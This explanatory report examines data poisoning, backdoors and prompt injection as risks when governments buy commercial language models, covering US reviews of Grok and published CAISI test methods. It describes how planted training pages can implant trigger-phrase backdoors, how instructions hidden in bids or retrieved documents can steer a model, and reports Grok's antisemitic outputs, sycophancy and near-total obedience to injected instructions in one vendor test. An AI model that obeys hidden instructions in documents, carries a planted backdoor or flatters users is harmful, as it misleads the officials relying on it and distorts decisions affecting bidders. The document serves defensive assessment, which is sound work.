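# Government security assessments of commercial AI models and the risk of data poisoning

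## What data poisoning is and what it means for a model in service

In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. This concerns governments because public agencies now buy large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, from companies that train them largely on text from the open web. The Pentagon is adopting commercial models through a platform called GenAI.mil, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. An agency that buys such a model did not choose the training data and mostly cannot inspect it. The agency's security assessors have to judge whether someone hostile has manipulated that data, and whether someone could still manipulate the data the model processes in daily use.

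Much of the vocabulary comes from research on attacks against machine learning. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a taxonomy of these attacks under the number AI 100-2. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), sorts attacks by the stage of a model's life at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. It traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance that gives agencies a common language. It sets no level of acceptable risk, so an agency cannot cite it as a test that a model has passed.

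### From the open web to an agency's files

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the preceding text. Pretraining adjusts the weights, θ, to make the total of −log p(next token | preceding text; θ) as small as possible over the whole training text. Every document adds terms to that total, and a planted document adds them in the same way as any other, because the calculation does not take into account who wrote a document or why.

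Developers pretrain models on more text than any staff could read. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens. Outsiders can therefore get material into the training data by publishing it where a developer's collection software will find it. They can also target a particular dataset, because some publishers distribute lists of web addresses instead of the text itself. An attacker can buy some of the domains on a list and replace their content. To help detect such changes, a publisher can issue a cryptographic hash for each page, a short fingerprint that lets the downloader check whether the page has changed since the publisher recorded it. The check doesn't catch a page that was already malicious at that point. Contractors who collect, filter or score text for the developer can alter it in bulk, and the developer's own employees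 may be able to change both the data and the training code.

A pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers fine-tune it into a product. Usually, the developer first trains the model on good answers written by people, then has people judge which of two answers is better. The developer uses those judgements to train a separate scoring model, then adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. The datasets are small compared with the web, and the people who write and rate the examples may work for an outside firm, so a contractor has a better opportunity to poison the data here than in pretraining. Vassilev and colleagues point to research in which poisoned ratings taught a model to let anyone who typed a particular word or phrase get past its refusals. Ordinary users can also influence a model, though more slowly, if the developer keeps their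 conversations or thumbs-up ratings and trains a later version on them.

The developer then either hosts the finished model as an online service or lets others download the weights. An agency often buys through an integrator, who may fine-tune the model again or run a private copy. Anyone who handles the weights along the way can tamper with them directly. NIST calls this model poisoning, and the 2025 edition separates it from data poisoning when discussing the supply chain. According to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, the change reflects how widely developers now build on models from other firms. Further training by an honest integrator may not remove the poisoning, since researchers have planted behaviours in pretrained models that survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training.

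The agency can add local knowledge to the model in two ways. It can fine-tune the model on its own records, which gives its record-keepers and IT contractors an opportunity to poison the training data. Or it can leave the weights unchanged and use retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. Insiders with editing rights and contractors who maintain the store can alter it. Outsiders are also a risk, because so much of what a government office files comes from them. Interested parties write bids, complaints, invoices and public comments knowing that the office will read them.

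### Attacks on the weights, attacks on the input, and faults with no attacker

When a model is in service, its answer depends on its weights and its context, which is all the input it has at that moment, including the operator's standing instructions, the retrieved passages and the user's question. Data poisoning changes the weights before the model goes into use, whereas prompt injection changes the context during use. Much of the confusion in public discussion comes from treating the two as the same.

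Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as a training-stage attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data. The adversary may want to degrade the model's overall performance, which is fairly easy to notice because ordinary accuracy scores fall. A targeted attack changes the answers to a few chosen questions and leaves the rest alone. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in training, that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. NIST calls the trigger a "backdoor pattern", and its glossary lists "trojan" as a near-synonym. According to the glossary, the trigger must be rare in normal operation, or users would grow suspicious. With text models, targeted and backdoor poisoning can be hard to tell apart, since a company's name can be both the subject of a question and the trigger.

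To use a backdoor, an attacker usually has to get material into the model's training data and later get the trigger in front of the model. The second step is hard if the model only processes an agency's internal memos, but very easy if it processes bids, because the attacker can submit a bid that contains the trigger.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data together as one run of text. A supplier's brochure could include an instruction to rank that supplier first, printed in white type on a white page. The official would not see it, but the model would still receive it, with nothing to mark it as less authoritative than the official's own request. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to SQL injection, the decades-old trick of typing database commands into a web form. They call it indirect prompt injection when the hidden instructions come from a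 third party's document or web page.

NIST puts a related attack, "knowledge base poisoning", under the same heading. The attacker slips material into the document store that a retrieval system searches. In one study NIST cites, a single crafted document served several hostile purposes. Despite the attack's name and everyday usage, NIST does not class it as data poisoning, because no training takes place and the model's weights do not change. The material need not contain any instruction; a forged inspection report could be enough. The difference between forged facts and hidden commands matters because software that screens documents for commands will pass a well-forged report.

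The trade press uses "data poisoning" more loosely. ExecutiveGov defines it as altering the information used to "train, improve and operate" a model, and discusses prompt injection under the same heading. *AI Data Security*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in May 2025 with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and foreign partners, is an official precedent for treating all these stages as one security problem, since it covers data from development through to operation. This makes sense for someone securing an organisation's data, but for someone assessing a purchase it obscures the most practical fact about any finding, which is whether the problem is in weights that only the developer can retrain or in documents that the agency can correct.

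Some press accounts describe data poisoning incorrectly. Wilkins's *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed* relays officials' reported view that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is more susceptible to data poisoning than other systems, and explains the term as new information leading models to "corrupt foundational training data". A model in service cannot do that. The training data are files on the developer's storage, which the model does not consult when it answers, and the weights stay the same until the developer retrains or replaces them. Falsehoods that a user types become part of that conversation's context, and some may return in a later conversation if the product has a memory feature, but they do not change the weights. The News International's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces scrutiny from federal agencies amid Pentagon-Anthropic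 standoff* wrongly presents the creation of sexualised images with Grok as something that could lead to data poisoning. Getting a model to produce forbidden output is misuse and does not require altering its training data.

Some AI systems continue training while in use, a practice called online learning, and their users can poison them. Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot released on Twitter in 2016, updated itself in real time from its conversations, and users corrupted it in less than a day. Attackers have also tried to mistrain Gmail's spam filter, which Google updated continuously from incoming mail, by sending it millions of messages. Vassilev and colleagues cite these cases in a warning about online learning. An agency should ask a vendor whether its product uses online learning. If it does not, the agency should worry about poisoned weights when a new version arrives.

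Biased data and sycophancy produce symptoms similar to those of data poisoning without any attacker. NIST's taxonomy leaves out flaws that arise without an adversary. A model trained on ten times as much text about a large supplier as about its small competitors may well describe the large one more confidently, though nobody intended it. Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with the user. If an official writes that one bid looks strongest and the model then finds reasons why it is, the cause is the official's remark together with fine-tuning that rewarded agreeable answers.

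US incident guidance now draws a similar distinction. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices for handling AI agents that exceed their instructions. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies count actions caused by prompt injection or by a deliberately backdoored model as "instructed", even though the instruction came from an adversary. The agencies reserve their new category of "control incident" for agents that depart from their mandate unprompted.

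### Four meanings of susceptibility

Calling a model susceptible to data poisoning can mean that its developer takes in data that outsiders can alter (exposure), that the model learns a planted behaviour from few examples (sensitivity in training), that it accepts false material it is given while in use (sensitivity in use), or that it already contains a backdoor. According to The News International, the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much US federal purchasing, called Grok "susceptible to corruption by biased data", which could describe at least three of these problems. These problems need to be measured and remedied in different ways.

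In a hypothetical case, a purchasing office uses a commercial model to summarise laptop bids and draft a ranking. An official notices that one bidder, Alder, ranks first more often than its prices and delivery record seem to justify.

On the exposure reading, the worry is that Alder, or a marketing firm it hired, has spent two years posting praise on review sites and forums in the hope that developers would collect it. Measuring exposure would require an inventory of the training data showing what share came from pages that anyone can edit or buy, when the developer collected them, which checks it ran, and who wrote and rated the fine-tuning examples. Questioning the model can't produce that inventory. The developer holds it, although its data suppliers hold parts, and a buyer sees it only if a contract or a regulator obliges the developer to show it. Only the developer can reduce exposure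 in the original training, by dropping sources or verifying them, but the agency can do the same for any records on which it fine-tunes. A high figure would not show that Alder did anything, because any model trained on the public web is exposed to some degree. Claiming that one model is more exposed than another requires comparable records from both developers, and a buyer who hears such a claim should ask whether anyone had them.

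Testers can measure by experiment how sensitive a model is to poisoned training data. For example, a tester could train several copies of a model on the same data, adding to each a different number of pages in which the phrase "ready at every desk" always accompanies a recommendation of the bidder Alder. The tester would then give each copy 300 sets of bids in two versions, identical except that Alder's bid contains the phrase in one of them. If one copy puts Alder first in 240 sets with the phrase and 90 without it, the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears) is 80 per cent. Alder wins 30 per cent without the phrase, so the phrase accounts for 50 percentage points. A copy trained without the planted pages should show no such gap. Repeating the test with fewer planted pages shows how many the attack needs. ExecutiveGov cites a joint study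 by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the developer Anthropic in which just 250 documents planted a simple backdoor.

Only the developer, or a laboratory with a comparable budget, can run this experiment on pretraining. Outside researchers can run the fine-tuning version on any model with public weights, and customers can run it where the developer sells fine-tuning as a service and its terms allow the test. The developer can respond to the results with better filtering or a more robust training method, but a buyer can only control its own fine-tuning data. The experiment measures how a training process responds to poison, so it can't show whether the agency's copy of the model was poisoned. That copy may come from a very sensitive process that nobody ever attacked, in which case its weights would contain no effects of poisoning.

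Sensitivity in use is much easier to test, and the agency can do it on its own. In this case, Alder's advantage comes from something in the file, such as a forged letter reporting that a competitor missed its deliveries or a page of invented customer ratings in an annex to the bid. The tester needs only black-box access, meaning the ability to send inputs and read outputs. The tester runs the same ranking with and without the false document, counts how often the order changes, and then varies the conditions. These include whether the file holds one forged letter or three that agree, and whether it also holds the genuine delivery record. Hidden instructions and an official's stated preference should each be tested separately, since a model whose ranking is unaffected by forged letters might still change it to match what the user prefers.

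The tester should also supply true corrections and count how often the model accepts them, because a low rate of accepting falsehoods may only show that the model rarely accepts new information. A model that disregarded every document would be immune to forged ones but useless for the job, since the purpose of retrieval is to let new material override what the model absorbed in training. A good result is a model that accepts true corrections far more often than falsehoods.

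This is also where the buyer can do most to fix the problem. The agency can restrict who may add documents to the store, keep bidders' claims apart from verified records, have the software show the source of each statement, or use the model only for the summaries and not for the ranking. The developer can train later versions to weigh sources better and to ignore commands in retrieved text. A purchasing office's model reads untrusted material every working day. Vassilev and colleagues regard current defences against prompt injection as incomplete and suggest that designers assume such attacks will happen whenever a model reads material of this kind.

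The remaining possibility is that the model already has a backdoor. In that case, somebody planted those pages, the model was trained on them, and Alder's bids now contain the phrase. Susceptibility in this sense is a property of one particular set of weights. With black-box access, a tester can try suspected triggers but has to guess them. If the phrase appears in one bid in 100,000, a trial on 1,000 randomly chosen bids has about a 1 per cent chance of including it. White-box access, meaning the ability to inspect the weights and internal activity, allows a more systematic search. The developer has this access, as does anyone when the weights are public, and a government evaluator may get it by agreement. Usually only the developer can search the training data for the planted pages. A trigger that reliably flips the ranking proves that the hidden behaviour exists, but a search that finds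 no trigger doesn't rule it out, because the tester may have looked for the wrong thing.

Removing a backdoor from a model's weights requires the developer or someone else who can retrain the model. A buyer can switch models or keep the trigger from reaching the model. For example, clerks or simple software could copy the price, specification and delivery date from each bid into a fixed form. If the model sees only the form, a phrase in Alder's covering letter never reaches it. This follows advice in the NIST taxonomy to treat the model as an untrusted component and design the system around it. Nobody needs to know what the trigger is, but the method fails if the trigger is one of the facts the form has to include.

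At first, the official in the purchasing office knows only that Alder keeps winning. A few controlled changes can narrow down the cause. If the advantage disappears when the office removes the retrieved documents, the problem is in those documents. If it disappears when the official stops mentioning a preference, the model was being sycophantic. If it depends on a phrase irrelevant to the bids' merits, there is serious reason to suspect a backdoor. If the office swaps the bidders' names and the advantage follows the name, something in the weights favours Alder. Black-box testing cannot show whether planted praise or a genuine reputation caused this, because both would look the same from outside. Only the developer's records of its training data could distinguish them.

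## The US government reviews of Grok, 2024 to 2026

Grok is the best-documented case of a commercial model that officials have called susceptible to data poisoning. At least three parts of the US government assessed it between 2024 and early 2026: the Pentagon's AI office, the NSA and GSA. Neither the NSA nor GSA appears to have published its review. Most of what the public knows about these reviews comes from one Wall Street Journal story of 27 February 2026, *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot*, and much of that story relies on unnamed sources. Documents or named officials support a smaller part of the record: GSA's purchasing agreement with xAI, a few statements to the press, a senator's letter and the Pentagon's announcements of August 2026.

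### The Pentagon's AI office and the NSA

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office declined to pursue any use of Grok during the Biden administration, which ended in January 2025, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal. They said the office had trouble tracing xAI's training data for the model, thought its safeguards were weak and believed it fell short of federal standards for responsible AI. They also said xAI had done too little red teaming, in which a company attacks its own system to find and fix weaknesses.

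Only the complaint about data sources bears directly on poisoning. An office that cannot trace the sources cannot tell how much of the data outsiders could have altered. That is a good reason for a buyer to hesitate, but it does not show that anyone poisoned the data. The complaint would count against Grok in particular only if the other developers had given the office better records, and nobody has said publicly whether they did.

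In November 2024 the NSA conducted a classified review of several language models. People familiar with the review told the newspaper that the agency found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with other models, including Anthropic's Claude, and that this discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. The public accounts do not specify the concerns. They may have involved training data, but they could equally have involved hosting, the handling of users' information or the software around the model. The NSA also reviewed an older model than the one GSA later tested, since xAI did not release Grok 3 and Grok 4 until 2025.

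The Pentagon's AI office changed course in July 2025, under the Trump administration, and gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, as it did Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. That same month, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, told DefenseScoop that xAI's own staff had caused this by updating the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) to push Grok towards a particular view. FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* (2025) similarly reports that someone apparently added an instruction to "not shy away" from certain claims, which xAI later removed. If these accounts are right, the episode was not data poisoning, because xAI changed the model's prompt and not its weights.

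Khlaaf's larger complaint was that the Pentagon had allowed much less time for testing and risk assessment on the four contracts than such work normally takes. The department had also recently halved the office that oversees operational testing. Her criticism applied to all four companies.

### GSA's two findings on Grok 4

GSA has reached two conclusions about Grok 4 that are hard to reconcile. In the summer of 2025, its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop that the agency approved "model families" that passed its evaluations. He planned to evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 together and take the results to GSA's safety board, and he stressed that the agency was measuring Grok, not deploying it. Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* recounts a later Wired report, based on documents Wired had obtained, that the White House had directed GSA's leadership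 to add Grok to the list of approved vendors.

The agreement followed on 25 September. GSA (2025) announced that each federal agency could buy Grok for 42 cents, under an offer that runs until March 2027. A GSA official told FedScoop that the AI safety team had tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 beforehand. The team had tried to reproduce the reported misbehaviour, looked for systematic bias and tried to identify the root cause. It passed the results to the office of the chief data officer, which decided that Grok 4 was usable within the safety team's guidelines.

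A GSA team later judged Grok much more harshly. In a report quoted by The News International, the team concluded that Grok-4 fell short of the "safety and alignment expectations" for general use across the government. The team circulated the report to senior officials at the agency. It also wrote that Grok's failures were not confined to unusual cases but "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", according to The Wall Street Journal.

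Testing in "unguarded configurations" may explain part of the difference. An agency can run a model with a system prompt (its own standing instructions) and filters on inputs and outputs, or with none of these. Grok 4 could be acceptable with these protections and fail badly without them. CyberScoop describes a commercial test that makes this plausible. The security firm SplxAI attacked Grok 4 without a system prompt, and the model obeyed hostile instructions in more than 99 per cent of prompt injection attacks. It scored 0.3 per cent for security and 0.42 per cent for safety, against 33 and 18 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o, also without a system prompt. SplxAI is a vendor, and its scores do not show how Grok behaves inside an agency's own software. The two GSA exercises may also have used different tests, or xAI may have changed the model between them, but outsiders can't tell without the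 reports.

Ed Forst, a former private equity executive, became head of GSA after the agency made its agreement with xAI. At his confirmation hearing he told senators that he had no part in the decision and was open to reviewing it, according to FedScoop (2025). In late December 2025 and early January 2026 he warned White House officials about Grok, according to The Insider, a Russian news outlet that summarised the Wall Street Journal's story. He and his staff thought the chatbot was too sycophantic towards its operator and too easily manipulated or corrupted through poor or biased data. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, heard about the concerns and contacted a senior xAI executive, who told her that the company was working on the problems. She was satisfied with the answer.

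Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, had also reassured Wiles that the government's Grok platform was separate from the public one, according to Daily Kos' *Elon Musk's awful AI scores another win, courtesy of Donald Trump*, a partisan blog post useful mainly for the newspaper reporting it repeats.

GSA kept Grok off USAi, a platform on which federal employees try out different models. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that this was largely for safety reasons, and that GSA officials were told in early 2026 to put xAI's logo on the site anyway. At the end of February the site displayed the logo but offered models only from Anthropic, Google and Meta. The safety explanation comes only from these unnamed sources. A GSA spokesperson had said in August 2025 that a model's absence from the platform did not mean it had been excluded or that a final decision had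 been made. According to The Insider, GSA also suspended its own employees' use of Grok for several months.

Other agencies could still buy Grok. Gruenbaum said in a statement that GSA had evaluated xAI's models through "a comprehensive internal review process", had "followed established procedures" and stood by its decision to keep Grok "on schedule". "Schedule" probably refers to the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* gives some idea of the procedures. It describes an AI Safety Team and a decision-making body, the EDGE Board, that oversees all of the agency's AI and data work. Gruenbaum's statement was on the record, while the contrary account of the USAi decision was not. But he did not dispute the quoted findings or say how the agency had weighed them. A listing in GSA's catalogue sets a model's price and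 terms, but does not show another agency whether the model is fit for a given job.

### Classified use and GenAI.mil

In the week of 23 February 2026 the Pentagon agreed to let Grok into classified systems. Political Wire's *Agencies Raise Alarms About Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reproduces the opening of the newspaper's story, which places the agencies' warnings before that decision. Until then Claude had been the only such model in classified use. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose, a term that xAI accepted. The contract dispute can therefore explain the timing, which is not evidence that the Pentagon had retested Grok and found the earlier concerns resolved.

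Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, stepped down about two weeks before the story appeared. His team had sent memos up the chain of command about Grok's safety problems and had questioned whether the model met government ethics standards. People familiar with the matter said he left partly because safety had become an afterthought. Johnson referred the reporters to a post in which he praised his team. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department was "excited" to have xAI on board and would soon deploy Grok on GenAI.mil.

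On 15 March, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a letter about the case with ten questions to be answered by 30 March (Warren, 2026). She asked for a copy of the agreement with xAI, a summary of the NSA's and GSA's concerns, and an explanation of how the department had dealt with each concern. She also asked whether the department had tested and evaluated Grok as it usually does for purchases, and what would protect the model from "cyberattacks, including data poisoning attacks".

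Warren's letter repeats what the Wall Street Journal reported about data poisoning, so it does not independently confirm the report. It also interprets the report more narrowly. The newspaper's definition covered "manipulated, biased or inaccurate data", which need not involve an enemy, but Warren presents the same sentence as a sign that Grok may be more at risk of malicious attack by US adversaries. If the fault the reviewers saw was simply bias, a defence against attackers would not help much.

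The Pentagon does not appear to have answered publicly. In October 2026, the senior minority members of two House committees were still requesting a closed-door briefing on the military's use of AI, including vendor contracts and cybersecurity safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (2026).

Civilian agencies had meanwhile shown little interest in Grok. After it had been available for eight months, Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* examined the government's 2025 inventory of AI uses. Of more than 400 entries that named a vendor, three involved xAI or Grok, compared with 234 for technology based on OpenAI's models, 33 for Google's and 26 for Claude. The inventory has some inconsistencies and usually leaves out national security work, so it understates military use. Low demand is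 also weak evidence about Grok's security, since agencies may have avoided it because of its reputation or because their staff already used something else.

Some agencies did go ahead with Grok. The Department of Agriculture sponsored xAI's application for FedRAMP High, the government's most demanding security authorization for cloud services, according to FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization*. The process involves more than 400 security controls and a third-party assessment, and could take a couple of years. The Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services, and the Office of Personnel Management were already using Grok to some degree.

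Grok reached GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026, together with a military version of ChatGPT. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that both had cleared Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest authorization for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. Their admission is therefore separate from the February agreement on classified systems. Impact levels concern the security of the cloud environment where an agency stores and processes its data. The clearance partly answers Warren's question about leaks, but her question about poisoning remains open because a securely hosted model can still have learned something false or accept a forged document.

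The Pentagon calls the product "Starshield AI's Grok for Government" in its release. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'* quotes a passage of the release in which the Pentagon suggests using the product for market research by purchasing staff and for managing supply chains. In both jobs, the model would read material from companies with an interest in the result.

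Less seems to have changed at GSA. *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency began charging for USAi around the start of September 2026, but there is no public sign that it has added Grok to the platform. On 29 September Musk reposted a claim that Grok was helping to power America.gov, a new government website. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok is now powering America.gov, the U.S. government's new AI hub* (2026) treats the claim as fact but cites only the repost.

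### What "more susceptible" could mean

People who had reviewed Grok in the government setting told the Wall Street Journal that recent testing showed it to be more susceptible than other models to data poisoning. The reporters explained this as bad data corrupting "the underlying data sets". The test, its figures and the list of models compared do not appear to be public. The claim must rely on one of the four meanings of susceptibility, some of which fit it better than others.

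Exposure of the data supply fits poorly, because testing a model does not reveal who could have edited its sources. The Pentagon AI office had trouble tracing Grok's data, which makes high exposure plausible but also means the office lacked the records it would have needed to compare Grok with its competitors.

The reporters' explanation suggests that the concern was Grok's sensitivity to its training data. To measure that, the reviewers would have had to train or fine-tune copies of Grok and other models on planted examples. xAI had released the weights of Grok 2.5 by September 2025, so a government laboratory could have fine-tuned that older model, but it would have needed access from xAI to test Grok 4. None of the public accounts mentions such an experiment.

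No one has publicly claimed that Grok contains a backdoor. The reviewers called it susceptible, which suggests they had not found a trigger. The NSA may know more than it has released, but its reported "security concerns" are too vague to support a guess about what that is.

That leaves sensitivity in use, which fits GSA's wording best. The News International quotes it as "sycophantic and susceptible to corruption by biased data". Daily Kos quotes a longer version from the newspaper, "too susceptible to manipulation or corruption by faulty or biased data". A tester can observe sycophancy, manipulation and "unsafe compliance" by changing the input and reading the output, and GSA had the access to do this. On this reading, the team found that Grok is too easily swayed by what users write or documents contain. The fault would be in how the model handles its input, and could exist without anyone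 having tampered with its training data.

The wording could also mean that the team found Grok's answers already leaned one way before anyone gave it anything to read. GSA had looked for systematic bias in its 2025 tests, which makes this plausible. In that case the problem would be in the weights, and it might be ordinary bias with no attacker involved.

GSA could settle the matter by testing Grok 4 and several competitors with the same controlled changes as in the laptop example and identical standing instructions. If Grok answers well on its own but follows false documents more often than its competitors do, the problem is sensitivity to material supplied during use. If its answers change only when an official states a preference, the problem is sycophancy. If its answers lean the same way without any added documents or stated preference, the cause is in the weights.

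The comparison should include true corrections as well as false documents. Suppose, using invented figures, that Grok accepts 70 per cent of false documents and 90 per cent of true corrections, while a competitor accepts 30 per cent and 50 per cent. Grok accepts false documents more than twice as often, but each model accepts true corrections 20 percentage points more often than false documents. Grok is then easier to influence but, by this measure, no worse at telling good information from bad. An agency that checks every document before the model sees it might prefer Grok, while one that gives the model unchecked bids should not. Without real figures for both rates, a claim that one model is "more susceptible" is hard to use.

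### Separate versions, promised fixes and later models

Gruenbaum's point that the government platform is separate addresses some of the criticism. The antisemitic output of July 2025 apparently came from instructions on the public service, which a separate platform does not have to use. Stricter instructions and filters might also prevent much of the unsafe compliance that GSA's team saw in configurations without safeguards. But if both platforms run the same weights, both contain whatever the model learned from bad data. An agency would need to know which parts differ before relying on the separation.

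xAI's promise of fixes is harder to credit or dismiss, because neither the company nor GSA appears to have published a new test. The promise does at least suggest that xAI accepted that something needed fixing.

Officials also found Grok effective at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. According to Daily Kos, one source told the newspaper that agencies had used Grok only in a few cases where they needed to "mimic a bad actor for defensive testing". The praise and the criticism may stem from the same trait. A model that readily does what it is told will play an enemy convincingly, but it will also be quicker to follow a hostile instruction hidden in a file. This does little harm in an exercise that uses invented data and needs an unscrupulous opponent.

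Other commercial models also have weak safeguards. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all produced information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The finding concerns dangerous requests, not poisoning, and it does not contradict the NSA. But it means that replacing Grok with a competitor would not necessarily solve the problem of weak safeguards.

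These findings apply to particular models at particular times. The NSA did its review in November 2024, and GSA's harsher report concerns Grok-4. The company can change the model behind its "Grok for Government" product. GSA approves whole families of models on the assumption that related models behave alike, but new training can remove a weakness or introduce one. Grok-4's failure is therefore a good reason to test a later version for the same faults, but neither that failure nor the September 2025 approval establishes how the later version behaves. An agency considering Grok now would have to test the model it will receive, with the instructions, filters and documents it intends to use.

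## What published government tests of commercial models measure

The NSA and GSA did not publish their reviews of Grok, but governments have published other tests of commercial models in enough detail to show their methods. Most come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests models for the US government, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which does similar work for the British government. CAISI was renamed CAISSI in 2026. Their published results mostly concern how well a model performs difficult tasks, including cyberattacks, and how easily someone can persuade or trick it into misbehaving. None of the results discussed here comes from a test for poisoned training data or a backdoor.

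### How testers set up an evaluation

A government can test a closed model, which runs only on servers its developer controls, by using it as any customer would. It needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release or with reduced safeguards. CAISI has voluntary agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the addition of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements allow testing before and after a model's release, in classified facilities if necessary, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. By the time of that announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased.

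Anyone can download an open-weight model, so testing one requires no agreement. To test GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). CAISI checked its configuration by reproducing Z.ai's own scores on two benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). It did not test Z.ai's online service, and it warns that the service could give different results, especially on security. An agency that rents a hosted model should therefore be careful about relying on a test of downloaded weights.

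Testers also have to decide which safeguards to leave on. Model-level safeguards are refusals that the model learned in training, while system-level safeguards are separate programs around the model, such as a filter that blocks requests about weapons. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because a refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task. In the GLM-5.2 study, CAISI tested the capabilities of the American comparison models with system-level safeguards off, but tested the security of the public versions with those safeguards on. Model-level safeguards stayed on in both sets of tests. A capability score and a security score for the same product can therefore describe different configurations, which may also explain part of GSA's conflicting findings on Grok 4.

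The choice of tasks can change the result considerably. Developers may have trained on the questions in a public benchmark, deliberately or not, so CAISI adds tasks that it has kept private. On 1 May, CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about as capable as two American models released two months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On CAISI's tasks, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

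On a public test of software repair, V4 scored 74 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 79. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which the model rewrites a program in another language, V4 scored 44 per cent and Opus scored 60. The wider gap on PortBench is consistent with V4 having seen some of the public questions in training, but PortBench may also be harder in ways that suit Opus.

CAISI combines each model's benchmark results into a single score with item response theory, a method from school and psychological testing. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fits these values to the results of many models on many tasks, then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success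 by ten.

GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. An overall score like this summarises skill reasonably well, but a backdoor triggered by one rare phrase would barely change it.

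The error bars show how much a score might vary because the tester used a limited number of tasks. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3 per cent of 285 hacking puzzles, with a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, which matches the usual formula, √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction, from roughly 34 to 45 per cent. CAISI has used both standard errors and 95 per cent confidence intervals in its charts, so readers have to check which one a chart shows. Neither measures whether the puzzles resemble the attacks or the office work that a buyer cares about.

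### Tests of what a model could do to others

Capability tests measure what someone could do with a model, including harming other people, while vulnerability tests measure what someone could do to the model, or to its owner through it. Governments have reasons to run both. The NSA cares whether a model can break into computer networks even if no agency buys it. A purchasing office that uses a model has more reason to worry that a bidder could manipulate it. Data poisoning is a vulnerability, so capability scores provide little information about it.

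The DeepSeek V4 evaluation contains only capability and cost results. It covers nine benchmarks in cyber operations, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI compared V4's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more. The evaluation did not test whether anyone could hijack V4 or had poisoned it.

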